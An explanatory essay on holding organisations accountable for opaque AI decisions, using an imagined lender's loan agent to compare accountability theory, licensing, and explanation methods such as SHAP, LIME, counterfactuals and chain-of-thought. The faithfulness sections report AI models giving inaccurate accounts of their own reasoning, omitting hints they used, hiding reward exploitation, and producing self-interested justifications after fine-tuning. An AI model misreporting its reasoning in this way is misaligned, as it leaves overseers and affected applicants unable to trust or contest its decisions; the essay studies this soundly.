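# Accountability for AI decisions that no one can explain or control, and whether withdrawing the system's licence is enough

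## What accountability requires and what counts as a licence

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Some of these systems only produce a score for staff to act on. Others are AI agents, which carry out a chain of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. The organisation's own staff may be unable to explain a given decision, predict the next one, or stop the system before it does serious harm. People who then call for accountability want somebody to answer for what happened. Some also want the system taken out of use, as in driving, medicine and banking, where an authority can revoke the licence of a holder who proves unfit.

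An imagined lender illustrates both demands. It holds a licence to lend from its country's financial regulator. It buys access to an AI model from the developer, the outside organisation that built it. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model to make decisions. An AI agent built on the model decides 12,000 loan applications a day, about one every seven seconds around the clock. The agent reads each application, fetches the credit record, approves or refuses the loan, and sends the letter without an employee looking at the case first.

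### The parts of an accountability relation

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) mentions a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. Writers on AI mostly use a narrower definition from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body that the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

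The actor can be a person or an organisation. Outsiders often cannot tell which of many contributors did what inside a large body, which Bovens discusses as the "problem of many hands". Courts and regulators often get round this by addressing the organisation as a whole. In the example, the actor is the lender, not the agent. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) compares the answering role to a company directorship: institutions confer it on those they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and bear the consequences, and nobody can sue an AI system or make it feel remorse. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) starts from much the same definition and finds that in too many cases people cannot even question today's AI, let alone sanction it. Kun treats this as a defect of the AI, but it is clearer to say that the lender is accountable for what its agent does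 and to ask whether the lender can meet that duty.

The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament, a superior or even a journalist. A press release does not meet this requirement because it is addressed to the public at large. The forum does not need to be the actor's employer or client. For example, a court can try a bank without having hired it.

The actor must give an account of its conduct, which after a failure usually includes reasons as well as facts. For the lender, conduct includes the refusal itself, the decision to buy this model, the tests that staff ran beforehand, and the choice to let the agent send letters that no employee has read. The forum can then question the actor about anything the account left out. Giving an account and answering questions about it together make up answerability, which is only one part of accountability.

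Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks it should include them, because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no power to punish but still obtain redress for people. Consequences can include a fine, a resignation, bad publicity, or a veto that blocks the actor's decision. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, also includes the standards against which the forum judges, which Bovens's definition leaves implicit. Those standards matter in the lender's case because a regulator with no agreed measure of an acceptable error rate has no basis for a verdict, however many questions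 it asks.

### Responsibility, liability, transparency and control

People also use "accountable" as a general compliment. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) distinguishes this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, which is the relation just described. Only the mechanism is relevant here, and it differs from several other things that people often call accountability.

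Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. Suppose a clerk notices that an applicant has misread a deadline and keeps quiet out of spite. She is to blame even though she breaks no law and nobody finds out or asks her about it. "Responsibility" can also mean only that someone helped cause something. Cranefield and Oren repeat the political scientist Melvin Dubnick's example of a bus passenger who leaves a seat empty. Two strangers meet across it and later marry, but no one calls the passenger to account for the marriage. Some philosophers also use "responsibility" for the duty to answer for one's actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates this duty from blame by putting the duty first: a person owes reasons, and becomes open to blame only if she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse.

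Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty. A firm can pay in full without answering for what happened. For example, a delivery company may have to pay for a garden wall that its driver knocked down, even though the company did nothing wrong. Its insurer settles the claim, and no one asks the company for an explanation. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) classes liability as a sub-concept of accountability. This usage is common, but it makes such cases hard to describe.

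Transparency means that information is available. A city might publish the source code of its parking-permit software but have no office that takes questions about it. Fox, as summarised by Cranefield and Oren, distinguishes between institutions' capacities to release information, to demand explanations, and to sanction or compensate. If institutions can only release information, people see only what is already on file. The power to demand explanations produces new information and a soft form of accountability, while hard accountability requires sanctions. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar view by a different argument. Transparency supplies information, interpretability makes it understandable, and an explanation conveys it to a particular audience, but a firm can ignore all of these unless someone can hold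 it to account for doing so.

Someone can also be accountable without being at fault, owing damages or informing the public. For example, a minister three weeks into her post appears before a closed parliamentary committee over a blunder from her predecessor's time. She is accountable because she has to explain the department's conduct and the members may call for her resignation, even though she did not cause the blunder, owes no damages, and testifies in private.

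Much of the worry about AI agents is about control. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, since orders, budgets and incentives also direct what an organisation does without anyone having to explain anything. He sees accountability as working after the fact, although an actor who expects questions will often behave differently beforehand.

### Permission to operate

Lindberg, another of the political scientists whom Cranefield and Oren survey, describes accountability as the counterpart of a transfer of power. One party lets another decide, but keeps the right to demand reasons and, if the reasons fail, to take the power back. Revoking a licence is a consequence of this kind, because the authority takes back the power it granted.

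Permission to operate, or an operating licence, means any legal authorisation that a firm needs to run or sell an AI system. Withdrawal ends that permission. Restriction narrows its terms, for instance by capping the size of the loans that the agent may decide or by requiring an employee to approve each refusal. Shutdown is the technical act of stopping the system, with or without a legal order. Legal and technical steps can happen separately. The lender may switch its agent off for an afternoon without losing any permission, and a firm that has lost its permission may leave a copy running.

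Most AI systems have no licence of their own. Regulators authorise some products that contain AI, such as certain medical devices, but the lender's case is more typical. The lender holds the licence to lend, and neither the model nor the agent has a licence that an authority could revoke. Withdrawing "the system's licence" therefore means using one of several legal powers over the firm, the product or a particular use of the product.

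### Why no one can read the model

Lenders have long used written rules. A rule such as "refuse if repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income" has an author who can explain why she chose 40 and not 35, and anyone who reads it can work out how it applies to a given application. A trained model has no author in this sense. Its developer sets up a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, of which a large model has billions. A training procedure runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the network does the task well. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that it designs the rules of training, but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

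Nothing in the trained model's numbers corresponds to a sentence about income or repayments. Each artificial neuron connects to thousands of others, and most seem to perform many functions at once, so an investigator cannot point to the line of code that caused a refusal. This difficulty comes more from the model's size and structure than from the fact that it learned from data. Williams and colleagues, drawing on guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, count simple linear models with few inputs among the most interpretable. A clerk can read a credit scorecard made of a dozen learned weights. The lender could have bought such a scorecard, so a forum can demand its reasons for choosing a large model instead.

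When a firm says that no one can explain its system, it may be describing either of two different obstacles. The lender lacks access. It sends data to the model and receives an output, but the developer keeps the weights, protected by a contract and a claim of trade secrecy. A better contract or a court order could remove that obstacle. Lack of access also affects who should answer for decisions. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that when public bodies buy software, answerability is only formal if citizens can demand answers from the administrator but not from the company that designed the software.

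The developer has all the numbers in the model but cannot interpret them. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its models arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Its researchers had built a method for tracing parts of a model's computation, but even on short, simple prompts it captured only a fraction of that computation, and people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. At two hours each, one day of the lender's applications would take 24,000 hours, and probably more, because loan files are much longer than those prompts.

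OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler by training models in which the great majority of weights are zero. Its researchers could then isolate the small circuit that closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. But these models were much smaller than the leading ones, and large parts of their computation remained uninterpreted. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the paper on this work, reports that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters is still a challenge. Developers find it hard to predict as well as explain what their models do, according to a passage of the International AI Safety Report 2026 that Computer Weekly quotes. A court order to hand over a model's weights therefore would not ensure that anyone could understand them.

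### Who asks, and what they want to know

Suppose the agent refuses a woman a loan of a size she has repaid twice before. She asks the lender why, and who answers for it. The regulator and the lender's board ask the same two questions in the same words. Bovens observes that public bodies face a "problem of many eyes", in which different forums want different information, apply different criteria and so tend to reach different verdicts. Private firms that deploy AI face the same problem.

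When the applicant asks "why?", she wants to know which facts in her file counted against her, whether they were correct, and what she could change before she applies again. By "who answers?" she means a person with the authority to take a fresh look at her case. On her own she is a weak forum, because she can ask questions but can hardly punish anyone, so she depends on a court or an ombudsman to give her questions any force.

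The regulator cares less about any single letter than about the pattern across 12,000 decisions a day. When it asks "why?", it wants to know whether the agent turns down some groups more often than their repayment records would justify, what tests the lender ran before deploying the agent, and who monitored the figures afterwards. When it asks "who answers?", it is looking for a legal person that it can fine or whose licence it can restrict, and perhaps for a named senior manager.

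The board is a forum for the lender's executives, but it speaks for the lender, as the actor, when the regulator asks questions. When the board asks "why?", it wants to know how management came to rely on this model, what the mistakes may cost and whether they will recur. It also asks "who answers?", meaning which executive signed the purchase and whether the contract allows the lender to recover its losses from the developer.

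One document will not satisfy all of them. A letter telling the applicant that her existing debts were too high gives the regulator no information about the other 11,999 cases, and a table of refusal rates doesn't tell her why she was refused. The British guidance that Williams and colleagues describe separates a "rationale" explanation, which covers why a decision was made, from a "responsibility" explanation, which covers who developed and manages the system and whom to contact for a human review. The lender can supply the second today by naming an office and a manager. Whether anyone can supply the first, in the sense the applicant has in mind, depends on how accurately the available methods for explaining a single decision report what produced it.

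## What explanation methods can show about an AI decision

The applicant asks why the lender refused her. No employee wrote the rule that the agent applied, so somebody has to reconstruct the reasons. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision, rather than reasons that only sound plausible. Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the decision is made, so they can be wrong even when they are fluent and detailed.

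To compare the methods, suppose the lender's agent gives each application an approval score between 0 and 1 and approves those that score 0.50 or more. The woman scored 0.20. For simplicity, suppose also that only her income and postcode affect her score.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs, called features. An analyst supplies the application, a way to run the model many times, and a baseline, which is a reference applicant or group for comparison. The method returns one signed number for each feature. SHAP, a family of methods that lenders use widely, computes these numbers from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint cost among the people who incurred it. SHAP applies the rule to features instead of people.

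The analyst needs to know what the model would do without a given feature, but the model cannot score a form with a hole in it. She therefore fills each hole with the baseline's value. With an average applicant as the baseline, the score is 0.50 when neither of the woman's own details is in place, 0.40 with her income only, 0.45 with her postcode only and 0.20 with both. Write v(S) for the score when the set S of her features is in place. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the Shapley value of feature i, out of a set N of n features, as

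$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The last bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the features already in place. The fraction weights each change so that the sum equals the average change over every possible order of adding the features. With two features, there are only two orders. Adding income first lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10. Adding it second lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.20, a change of −0.25, so the average for income is −0.175. Adding postcode changes the score by −0.05 when it goes first and by −0.20 when it goes second, an average of −0.125. The two averages add up to −0.30, which is the gap between her score and the baseline's.

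The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of inputs. Pratama and Tseng (*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, 2026) built a credit model with 17 input columns, which can be ordered in more than 350 trillion ways. Software for models of that size works from a sample of those orders.

If the woman had an average income and nothing else about her changed, her score would rise by 0.25, from 0.20 to 0.45. The Shapley value for her income, −0.175, is smaller in size than this effect because it averages the effect of income in her case with its effect for an imaginary person who has her income and an average postcode. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes attribution from causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened to change a feature. Most attributions support causal claims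 only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

In Pratama and Tseng's loan model, a previous default on the applicant's record ranked sixteenth of 17 features by attribution, which suggests that it hardly counted. But the lender's own loan grade already reflected past defaults, so the model could pick up the same information from the grade. A refusal letter based on the attributions would describe the model correctly but omit that the applicant's previous default had counted against her.

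The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the lender compares the woman with a typical approved applicant, who earns more than average and lives in a postcode that the model favours. The score is now 0.80 with neither of her details, 0.60 with only her income, 0.50 with only her postcode and, as before, 0.20 with both. The same formula gives −0.25 for income and −0.35 for postcode, so postcode has replaced income as the main reason even though the model, the woman and the refusal are unchanged.

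Both baselines are legitimate. The average applicant is suitable for explaining why she scored below the norm, and the approved applicant for explaining why she failed where others passed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses the second to draft a lender's reasons for refusal. It compares the applicant with several real applicants who passed, averages the results, and treats the group of features with the largest share as the leading candidate reason. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) states that the criteria for choosing a baseline can be unclear. A lender that wants to avoid discussing postcodes has a motive to choose the average applicant, so a regulator should ask for the baseline along with the attributions.

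Some versions of SHAP instead handle missing features by averaging the model's output over past cases that match on the remaining features, so correlations in the data can affect the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple model to predict the progress of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but this version of SHAP still gave those seven non-zero attributions. Applied to the lender's agent, this method could wrongly suggest that the agent relies on an applicant's sex, or make a harmless feature look important because it correlates with a harmful one.

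### Disagreement between attribution methods

LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the attributions. An analyst who runs both SHAP and LIME on the same refusal may get two different lists of reasons.

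To find out how often explanations of AI decisions conflict, Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 21 had often met conflicting explanations. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The team then ran six explanation methods on models trained with four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They checked whether each pair of methods picked out the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, possibly because their records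 had 20 features instead of seven. However, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on the photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When the team showed users pairs of conflicting explanations, 86 per cent of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to choose.

To reduce this conflict, the later paper *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models for agreement between explanation methods as well as accuracy. The lender then does not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement does not establish faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. They take this to mean that which method counts as correct usually depends on which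 requirements one prefers to keep. They propose that anyone who publishes attributions complete a ten-item checklist of the assumptions behind them.

The problem has persisted in credit scoring, where Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but had no statistically significant agreement on the order. LIME's top feature, outright home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. They had planned to average the two sets of scores for a more robust answer, but concluded that averaging conflicting rankings does not produce a consensus. A list of likely factors would therefore be easier to defend than a claim about which factor came first. Some features also varied in whether they raised or lowered the estimated risk. Income raised it for about half of the applicants examined and lowered it for the rest, although part of that variation may be genuine, since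 the same income can be ample for a small loan and insufficient for a large one.

Small technical choices can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced exact ages with coarser values and left the model unchanged. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people. But for 45 to 94 per cent, depending on the set-up, the predicted class stayed the same while the SHAP attributions changed by a large amount. A lender could therefore alter its stated reasons for thousands of refusals by making one data field coarser, with hardly any effect on who gets a loan. The paper also reports that LIME's results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from one run to the next than SHAP's.

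### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the outcome: "you would have been accepted if your income had been £31,000". The analyst supplies the application, a way of running the model, a list of the features that may change, and a measure of how big each change is. The method returns an altered application that the model accepts. If x is the original application and f the model's score, it looks for the x′ that solves

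$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge 0.50$$

where d measures the distance between the two applications. The answer is the smallest change that flips the decision.

Several different changes may reverse the decision. Suppose the woman earns £24,000, the average applicant £28,000 and the typical approved applicant £31,000. The scores from the two Shapley examples then give three true counterfactuals. She would have passed with an income of £31,000 in her own postcode, which scores 0.50. She would also have passed on her present income in the approved applicant's postcode, which scores 0.60. An income of £28,000 and the average applicant's postcode would have been enough together, scoring 0.50, but neither would have been enough alone. Someone at the lender has to decide how the distance measure weighs a £7,000 pay rise against a house move, and that determines which counterfactual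 describes the smallest change.

An advantage of a counterfactual is that anyone who can run the model can check it by submitting the altered application and seeing whether it passes. It also answers part of the applicant's question. The regulator would probably learn more from a counterfactual that changes only the postcode, showing that a person with the same finances gets a different answer because of her address, but a lender free to choose would be more likely to send one that changes her income. The applicant cannot know that other versions exist unless somebody makes the lender look for them.

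A counterfactual does not show how the model combines its inputs, or whether the combination makes sense. It also assumes that all other inputs stay the same, but changing one can change another. If the woman changes jobs to earn £31,000, her time with her current employer drops to zero, and the model may penalise that. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

Even with the same model, the promise may not hold if trivial differences in the inputs change the score. Pratama and Tseng changed the inputs of their credit model by about one per cent and found that the estimated probability of default moved by 0.078 on average, and by as much as 0.33. With such a model, an applicant who reached the stated income could still fail because her other figures had shifted slightly. The lender would do better to search for a change that passes with some margin, although the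 applicant would then have to do more than the strict minimum.

### The model's own stated reasoning

Since the agent runs on a language model, the lender can ask it for its reasons and get a readable reply. But the model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the refusal. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps, before they answer. The model draws on this text as it continues, so the text can at least influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

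Some lenders may hope to combine both approaches by computing attributions and having a language model put them into words. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small language model, giving it the four strongest factors and telling it not to invent anything. In the one case they audited in detail, a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 a year wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model put the chance of default at 94 per cent. The written rationale gave the applicant's age, income and venture plans as reasons for the high risk, although the attributions scored all three as lowering it. It omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. One case cannot give a failure rate, and a larger model might do better, but the text read well enough to pass a casual review. A simple program that compared each claim with the attributions would have caught the errors.

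No such answer key exists when the model explains its own decision, so researchers test the explanation indirectly. *Position* (2026) describes a test based on counterfactuals. The tester changes the factors in the prompt that the chain of thought described as decisive, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implied. If the agent writes that it refused the woman because of her debts, the tester lowers the debts and runs the application again.

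In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a note suggesting an answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When the team trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models came to use the hints more, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

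*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, and in 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, with no clear link to model size. The share also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4 per cent for a supposed leak of the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. A loan file may contain a similar hint, such as a note that a previous reviewer favoured refusal.

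These percentages depend partly on how they were measured. Young used another language model to judge whether the reasoning had relied on the hint, and found an overall rate of 69.7 per cent. A second procedure, which searched for key phrases and sent doubtful cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6 per cent on the same data. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the two figures were 53.9 and 97.3 per cent. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues. He suggests that his more explicit hints, a newer version of the model and a looser criterion may explain the difference.

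Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words that referred to the hint. He found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He takes this as a sign that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, which seems too strong, because a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. The gap still matters to the applicant, because the lender sends her the final letter and not the chain of thought.

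Other evidence is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies which found that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. It also cites work showing that models often keep writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer. An agent might therefore explain its decision on a complicated file more reliably than an easy refusal, but this would need to be tested. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in responses to ordinary questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and arguing for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that tests of faithfulness use standards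 that depend on particular tasks, so a good result on exam questions may not carry over to loan files.

Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that even an unfaithful chain of thought, one that does not exactly mirror the computation, may help people detect bad behaviour. If the agent writes that it refused someone because of her surname, the lender should stop and investigate. An innocent-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence that the decision was fair, because it may omit the factor that mattered.

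Training and instructions also shape the reasons a model gives. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models, training them further on a narrower set of examples. One version of each model learned from examples that followed ordinary norms of fairness, and another from examples that broke them. The team then gave the models 100 dilemmas in which an AI assistant or administrator had to reveal or conceal something, and two of the researchers classified samples of the reasons the models gave.

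Without special instructions, the original LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40 per cent of the sampled responses and moral principles in another 40 per cent. After the norm-breaking training, 85 per cent of its reasons were self-interested, such as protecting a reputation. When the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes, stressed honesty and fairness, every version of LLaMA cited moral principles in all the sampled responses. A prompt of the opposite kind made 85 per cent of the original model's reasons self-interested. Each figure is based on about 20 responses, so one response shifts it by about five percentage points. The norm-breaking training changed the Qwen model less, and about 70 per cent of its reasons remained moral ones. The third model, Pixtral, shifted in the same direction as LLaMA but also produced many incoherent answers.

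Nguyen and colleagues argue that such rationales are worth auditing even if they are post-hoc, because they reveal a model's priorities. But they did not test whether the stated reasons produced the choices, so their evidence shows only that the wording of the reasons partly reflects the training data and the prompt. They also found that the norm-breaking LLaMA usually gave wrong answers with internally consistent justifications, which are harder to contest than muddled ones. Because the lender writes its agent's system prompt, it can influence the account that a regulator would use to judge it, so the regulator should ask to see the prompt too.

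Stated reasoning will not necessarily become easier to rely on as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that this model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Inspection of the model's internal workings

Researchers with access to a model's weights can study its computation without relying on the model's own explanation. They record the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, and try to match patterns in them to concepts that a person can name. The matches they find describe only part of the computation.

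A probe, one of the simpler tools, is a small classifier that researchers train to read a single property from the activations. Young mentions studies that used probes to look for information about an answer's correctness that the chain of thought left out. A probe can show that such information is present, but the model may not have used it. To test whether it did, researchers alter the activations and watch the output. In the tracing work described earlier, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an intermediate pattern that stood for Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Neither SHAP nor a written rationale provides this kind of causal evidence.

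The same work found that Claude's explanation of its own arithmetic was unfaithful. Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the result, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

As of late 2026, investigators can use inspection to answer some narrow questions about a suspected factor. Suppose the regulator believes that the agent infers applicants' ethnicity from their names and addresses. With the developer's help, specialists could train a probe to detect that inference, suppress the pattern it finds, and rerun a sample of refused applications. If some were now approved, the regulator would have strong evidence that the inference mattered. If none were, the regulator still couldn't rule it out, because the probe might have found only one of several places where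 the network stores the information.

Explaining why the woman was refused is a much larger task, because nobody has told the specialists which factor to look for. They would have to find everything that influenced the decision, including combinations of factors that have no name. Anthropic's tracing was slow and incomplete even on very short prompts, whereas the agent reads a whole loan file and may write pages of reasoning in which each word depends on those before it. The published results of that work, and of OpenAI's work on sparse models, fall well short of fully explaining one business decision.

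Even a complete trace would end at the score of 0.20. It would not show why the lender set the cut-off at 0.50 or let an agent make the decision. The lender's managers made those choices and can explain them without access to the model.

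## Whether accountability needs an explanation

If no one can say faithfully why the agent gave the woman a score of 0.20, it may seem that no one can hold the lender to account for refusing her. The argument runs as follows:

1. To hold a firm to account, a forum must judge the firm's reasons.
2. To judge those reasons, the forum needs an explanation of the decision.
3. The AI system's decisions have no faithful explanation.
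4. Therefore no forum can hold the firm to account for them.

Bovens's definition supports the claim that a forum must judge reasons, because it requires the actor to justify its conduct as well as report it. (A court can sometimes order compensation without hearing any reasons, but that is liability rather than accountability.) However, "reasons" can mean either the lender's reasons, which are those its managers had for choices such as buying this model, or the inputs and computation that produced the score behind one refusal. The conclusion follows only if judging the lender always means judging the computation behind each score.

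Investigators can use counterfactuals and inspection to answer some narrow questions about a decision faithfully, even if they can't fully explain how a large model reached it. It is therefore also too sweeping to say that the decisions have no faithful explanation. Most of the dispute, though, is about whether a forum needs an explanation at all.

### Accuracy without explanation

Alex London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) points out that medicine has long managed without the kind of explanation critics demand of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Evidence that patients got better justified both drugs. But plausible explanations have often misled doctors into using treatments that proved useless or harmful. London concludes that a hospital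 should not give up accuracy for a system it can interpret, provided someone has carefully tested the more accurate system for the task at hand.

On this view, the regulator should ask the lender for test results without examining how the model works. But in medicine, doctor and patient usually want the same outcome, so a drug that works serves them both. In lending, an accurate model serves the lender, and the applicant may have a fair complaint even about an accurate prediction, for example if it relies on her postcode.

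Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) ask in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* whether critics hold machines to a standard that people would fail, and argue that both should meet similar standards. An appeal court accepts a judge's reasons stated in terms of beliefs and aims, without examining the judge's brain, even though people are often wrong about why they made a decision.

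There is some truth in this, but a human's reasons also commit her to acting consistently afterwards. A loan officer who says she refused someone because of an unsteady income is expected to treat the next such applicant the same way, and her manager can challenge her if she doesn't. The agent's written reasons carry no such commitment unless somebody tests whether its behaviour matches them. The agent's hidden biases also affect 12,000 applicants a day, while one officer's affect only the applications she handles. But the agent is easier to test in one respect, because the regulator can run it again on the same file with a different postcode, which it can't do with a loan officer who remembers the case.

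### Judging tested outcomes

If explanations are so unreliable, a forum might judge results instead. Some British financial firms already favour this. In late 2025 the Bank of England, which supervises banks and insurers, held three roundtables, one with smaller and UK-focused banks, one with global banks and one with insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants thought their traditional way of validating models was no longer sustainable. They considered its emphasis on understanding how a model's inputs lead to its outputs untenable or not fully effective for increasingly complex AI. Participants also thought that AI agents strained the idea of a human in the loop, where a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. Several suggested putting more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes of the whole system.

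These are the firms' views, not the Bank's, and firms have an interest in a standard of proof they can meet. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of the consortium, a standing discussion group, also stressed outcome-based validation, paired with stronger oversight of outside suppliers.

The lender could run an outcome test without examining the inside of the model. It would first set limits, such as a maximum default rate among borrowers and a maximum gap in refusal rates between groups with similar repayment records. Staff would then run the agent on past applications that were not used to train it. They would track the same figures in live use, and restrict or stop the agent if it crossed a limit.

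Refusals are hard to test in this way, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender can estimate how many would have by lending to a random sample of the people the agent would refuse. Suppose the agent refuses 4,800 applicants a day and the lender approves a random one in a hundred of them anyway, which makes 1,440 loans in a 30-day month. If 1,224 of these borrowers repay, the rate is 85 per cent. A lender that needs 95 per cent to break even can then show that its refusals make sense as a policy. But the same rate implies that about 4,080 of the 4,800 people refused each day would have repaid, and the lender can't tell from the test which ones.

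A dangerous model can also do well in tests on past data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients in the records had in fact died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. A model that relied on this pattern could predict past deaths accurately and then recommend sending asthmatics home. The researchers spotted the problem because this model consisted of readable rules. They decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody would notice.

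London could reply that nobody had tested the system by letting it decide which patients to send home. Such a trial would probably have exposed the error, but some patients would have been harmed in the process.

### Reasons to demand an explanation anyway

Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and, for serious decisions, use models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model in every case, the explanation could replace it.

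Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate than opaque ones, at least when the data come as a table of meaningful columns. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In data from one Florida county, a few if-then rules about a defendant's age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. She proposes that nobody use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well.

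Much of the lender's data is in tables, so it should at least build a scorecard and report how much less accurate the scorecard is than the agent. If the difference is negligible, the lender has no good reason to give applicants decisions that it can't explain. If the agent is much more accurate, perhaps because it also reads letters and bank statements, Rudin's argument has less force and London's has more.

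A readable rule can still be hard to justify. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish models that nobody can read from models whose rules people can read but not make sense of. Suppose the scorecard deducts points from applicants who type their names in capitals, because such applicants repaid less often in the past. The woman can see why she lost points and still not know why a lender should treat her worse for it. To judge that, a forum has to know what the developers wanted to predict, which data they used and which alternatives they rejected. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document these choices, which would help explain the model even if nobody could trace how it produced a particular score.

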